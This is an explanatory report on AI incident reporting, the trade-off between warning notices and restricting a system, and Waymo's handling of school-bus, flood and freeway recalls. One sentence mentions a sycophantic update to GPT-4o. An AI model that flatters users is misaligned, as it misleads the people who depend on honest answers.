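The last duty covers less than the letter described earlier. The deployer must tell people that they are subject to the system, but does not have to tell them how often the system is wrong about people like them.

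Retraining quickly after a serious incident can destroy evidence of its causes. The provider must investigate and correct the problem, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. It should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version and its software before retraining. If the provider does not yet have all the facts, Article 73 lets it send an incomplete report first.

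Most of this has no practical effect yet. The European Union has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, so it seems it will not apply to any system until the rules defining them take effect.

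Many existing systems will be exempt for longer, because the rules apply to a system already on the market or in use by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If the invented model screened job applicants for a private company, the company could keep using it after 2027 without any of these duties. It is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a significant change.

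Guidance is also still incomplete. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented only a draft, almost eight weeks late. A template for monitoring plans is due by September 2027. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency has published its own guides. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, one of them lists clear communication about a system's performance and the consequences of using it as part of a good monitoring plan.

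One transparency duty did start on time. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to disclose when people are interacting with an AI system, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). People in the EU are therefore currently more likely to learn that a system is AI than where it fails.

In the United States, reporting rules for medical devices cover AI software that counts as a device. Under Part 803 of the federal device regulations, a manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same limit applies to a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. If the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it has five working days to report. Hospitals must report such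 deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally report this to the FDA within 10 working days.

Incident reports are a poor way to detect a performance gap, because they start with harm to a particular person. A model that misses 16 of every 100 sick patients instead of 8 may never produce a case that looks unusual to the doctor involved. Only someone who counts the errors can see the increase, so the duty to monitor matters more here than the deadlines for reporting incidents.

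### Whether disclosure only moves responsibility

Issuing a warning requires very little of an organisation. Critics can fairly object that it makes readers responsible for the model's errors without reducing their number. Among the open questions about monitoring, Rao and colleagues list how to reduce the burden on users.

The invented example shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose the site relied on the notice alone and left each member of staff to follow it or not. Let q be the share of partner cases that staff decide for themselves, at $5 a case and with an error rate of 8%. Each week,

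errors on partner cases = 64 − 48q

net saving = $1,920q − $1,000q = $920q

If staff follow the notice half the time, 40 errors a week remain and the site saves $460. If the software automatically sends every partner case to a person, 16 errors remain and the site saves $920. The notice can at best equal the automatic rule, so an operator who can restrict the system has no good reason to issue a notice instead.

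But a notice, unlike a restriction, can also help people whose cases the model has already decided. If the model decided partner cases for eight weeks before human review began, it handled 1,600 of them and got about 512 wrong. Changing how the site handles future cases won't correct those errors. Deciding all 1,600 again would cost $8,000 and leave about 128 errors, which would save $15,360 if the decisions could still be reversed. People can ask for a new decision only if they know something went wrong.

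Disclosure also lets people refuse to use a system. A hospital that knows a model's error rate for patients like its own can decide not to buy it, and a patient can ask for a doctor's opinion instead. People have a real choice only if the alternative is available without much burden. An applicant who accepts a model's decision to avoid waiting three months for a human one has not chosen freely.

Outsiders can also test a published figure. Epic had made a claim about how well its sepsis program performed, so researchers could compare that claim with results in hospitals and show that the program did worse. A vague warning gives them nothing to test, and it may even protect the supplier, who can answer later complaints by saying that the notice mentioned possible errors.

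### When a warning is not enough

A notice about a system's limits helps only if users can act on it. When a sepsis model misses a patient, no alert appears, so nothing prompts a nurse to question the model. A warning that the model often misses patients who have just had surgery would help only if nurses checked all of those patients without waiting for an alert. If they don't have time, the hospital should stop relying on the model for that group.

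The same problem arises when nobody can recognise the affected cases. Suppose the partner agency stopped using source code P and its cases became indistinguishable from the rest. The site could then warn staff only that 14% of all answers are wrong, which would not help them choose which ones to check. It would have to leave every decision to the model or every decision to people. Using people would cost $5,000 a week and prevent 60 errors, so stopping the model would be cheaper if each error costs more than about $83 ($5,000 / 60).

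At $40 an error, then, the site would keep the model running. But operators often count only their own expenses, such as handling a complaint. If a wrong decision also costs the person concerned $50 in lost income, the total cost is $90 and the site should stop using the model. Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to suspend use, regardless of this calculation, as soon as they have reason to think that the system, even when used according to its instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights within the meaning of the Act.

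## How Waymo handled school buses and flooded roads

Waymo has had to choose several times between restricting its driverless taxis and letting them keep running while it corrected a fault. In late 2025, its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and Waymo kept them running while it updated their software. In April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept away one of its cars. The company restricted the whole fleet the same day, but it took months to improve the software.

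The best evidence on both cases comes from recall reports, which companies must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). No cars went to a workshop for these recalls, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and could change the software or the operating limits itself.

| | School buses | Flooded roads |
|---|---|---|
| First event in Waymo's recall report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 |
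| Restriction | Refused, after a request on 20 November | Same day, then wider pauses in May |
| New software | 5–17 November 2025 | In use by September 2026 |
| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 |
| Next known incident | 1 December 2025 | About 20 May 2026 |

### Why the cars drove past school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, is extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes failed to do so. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in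 the way, and the car drove on.

By this account, the software had changed but the buses and their signals had not, so the defect resembles OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o more than a distribution shift.

The defect explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin Independent School District alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. Atlanta schools counted nine violations between May 2025, three months before the faulty release, and January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Distribution shift may have caused some of these, through unfamiliar buses or road layouts, but no public evidence confirms it.

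Public sources also do not show whether Waymo retrained any model on data from the incidents. In the recall report, the company says its vehicles now prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

### Austin's request and Waymo's refusal

Waymo's engineers found the defect in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The correction reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

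Waymo also wrote to the school district on 5 November that updates were in place, according to the local news outlet Community Impact. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student was still crossing the road. Some of these cars may not have had the correction yet, because the rollout had just begun. People outside the company need to know which cars have a remedy, and since when, to judge whether it works.

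On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Over five school days, those periods total about 41 hours, a quarter of the week. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused. The district said the company disagreed with its assessment of the risk.

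Waymo could point to a strong safety record. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites company figures showing 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. A pause could cause injuries as well as prevent them if Waymo's passengers rode with human drivers instead. Waymo also said in its recall report that no car had hit anything because of the defect, and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as cars passed the buses.

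Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, criticises Waymo in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He also argues that if the behaviour was new, the miles Waymo's cars had driven on earlier software could not show that the new version was safe around buses. The dates support his second argument. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the faulty release.

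A good average is also compatible with a high risk near school buses, because cars spend so little time near them. One of Koopman's readers objected that worse performance in rare situations may be worth accepting if the cars prevent many injuries overall. That would be a good argument if Waymo could only drive everywhere or not at all, but Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. As far as he knows, it did neither. Either would have kept most of the benefit of safer driving, so Waymo's record is a better reason to refuse a complete stop than to refuse any restriction.

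Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo said that after the November update its cars did better than human drivers. These claims cover different periods, so both could be true.

Austin's figures allow a partial check on the earlier period. The district sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 194 a week if the school year has 36 weeks. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week, about 0.8% of the total. They therefore did worse than human drivers if they made up less than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and ten times worse if they made up 0.08%. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had met a stopped school bus. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars did worse than human drivers.

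### Violations after the correction

The district's 20th citation came on 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the November update. Waymo decided on a recall the next day and filed it on 10 December. The recall's remedy was that same update, so the district was counting one fix twice when it later complained that violations had continued after both an update and a recall.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two cars. The cars then committed two or three more violations, according to the district's transport director, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

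A session like this can show whether the cars recognise different buses and their lights, but it can easily miss a rare failure. If the cars met a bus 200 times that day and the software wrongly drove on once in every 1,000 encounters, the session would have had only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. A parking lot also lacks ordinary traffic, and the known defect arose from predictions about other vehicles.

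The best-documented violation had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied.

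Correcting the August defect could not have prevented this violation, because the car stopped properly and then followed bad advice. A full test of the remedy would have had to include the remote workers, and perhaps a rule that two of them must agree before a car passes a possible school bus. The restriction the district had requested would have prevented the violation, since 7:55 falls within the restricted morning hours. The car was empty, so keeping it parked would not have put a passenger into a human-driven car.

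By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, five more than by 20 November. That is a lower rate than before, but the period included the winter holidays. If schools were open for five of the eight weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance, so the count could not yet show whether the correction had helped.

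In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. In Austin, most of the violations up to mid-January happened before the installation was finished, so NHTSA probably knows of many incidents that happened later or elsewhere.

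Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, it is much stronger evidence than the company had in December. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the old rate Waymo would have received about 30 citations in that time in Austin alone. With none, the true rate is probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate, provided that the cars met buses about as often as before.

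Citations can miss violations, however. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. It is also unclear whether the improvement came from the cars' software, the remote workers or changes in where and when the cars drive.

### Flooded roads

Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio in February 2026. In early April, floodwater stranded one of its cars there, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). On 20 April, another empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into a creek.

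The flooding case is closer to distribution shift than the school bus defect is. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the cars may have had this fault for four years before Waymo took them to a city where sudden floods exposed it. But training the system to recognise floods would not have been enough, because this car had already detected the water and the system also had to respond differently.

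On the day of the accident, Waymo paused its San Antonio service and restricted its cars everywhere. It used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided on a recall. On 11 May, NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy but told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

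Waymo imposed the restriction quickly, but it was incomplete. It targeted faster roads, so it may not have covered flooded city streets. About a month later, Waymo cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta, and one stalled with water almost up to its headlights. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, including San Antonio, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports.

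Waymo did not resume carrying passengers in San Antonio until September, about five months after the accident. By then, new software had made the cars better at detecting floodwater and choosing a route around it, and Waymo had changed its alerts to respond faster to heavy rain. The cars first drove in the city for a few weeks without customers, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The service opened to all riders there in October. News reports do not identify the new software as the final remedy that NHTSA had asked for, so it is unclear whether Waymo has formally completed the recall.

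Floods disrupted Waymo's service again on 18 November, when the company paused service in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). If the cars stopped because they had detected the water, they avoided the mistake of the car in San Antonio. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, so Waymo still needs to keep its cars off streets that are about to flood.

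### Deciding when to lift a restriction

Waymo has also restricted freeway driving three times in 2026. In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo lifted the first restriction once it had improved how its cars detect and respond to freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it found and addressed the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

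Waymo cars entered closed lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

The nine days between the first installation and the return in June were probably too short to test the software on the road. The incidents came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November, perhaps because a single confusing closure can mislead every car that reaches it. Clusters can be far apart even if nothing has improved. The number of different closures the cars have handled correctly would be a better measure than the number of days without an incident.

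Floods are harder to test for, because a restriction that keeps cars away from deep water also prevents Waymo from learning how the cars would handle it. Waymo could test the new software by driving around San Antonio without customers, but only when it rained hard. In a dry month, it would have to use simulations or flood a test track.

School buses run every school day, so Waymo could have tested that correction on the road much sooner. At the old rate of violations, Austin had about a 5% chance of going two school weeks without one, so two clean weeks would have been good evidence of some improvement. If the cars had carried safety drivers during school hours, a driver could have braked on 1 December, and Waymo would still have learned that its cars were not yet reliable around buses.
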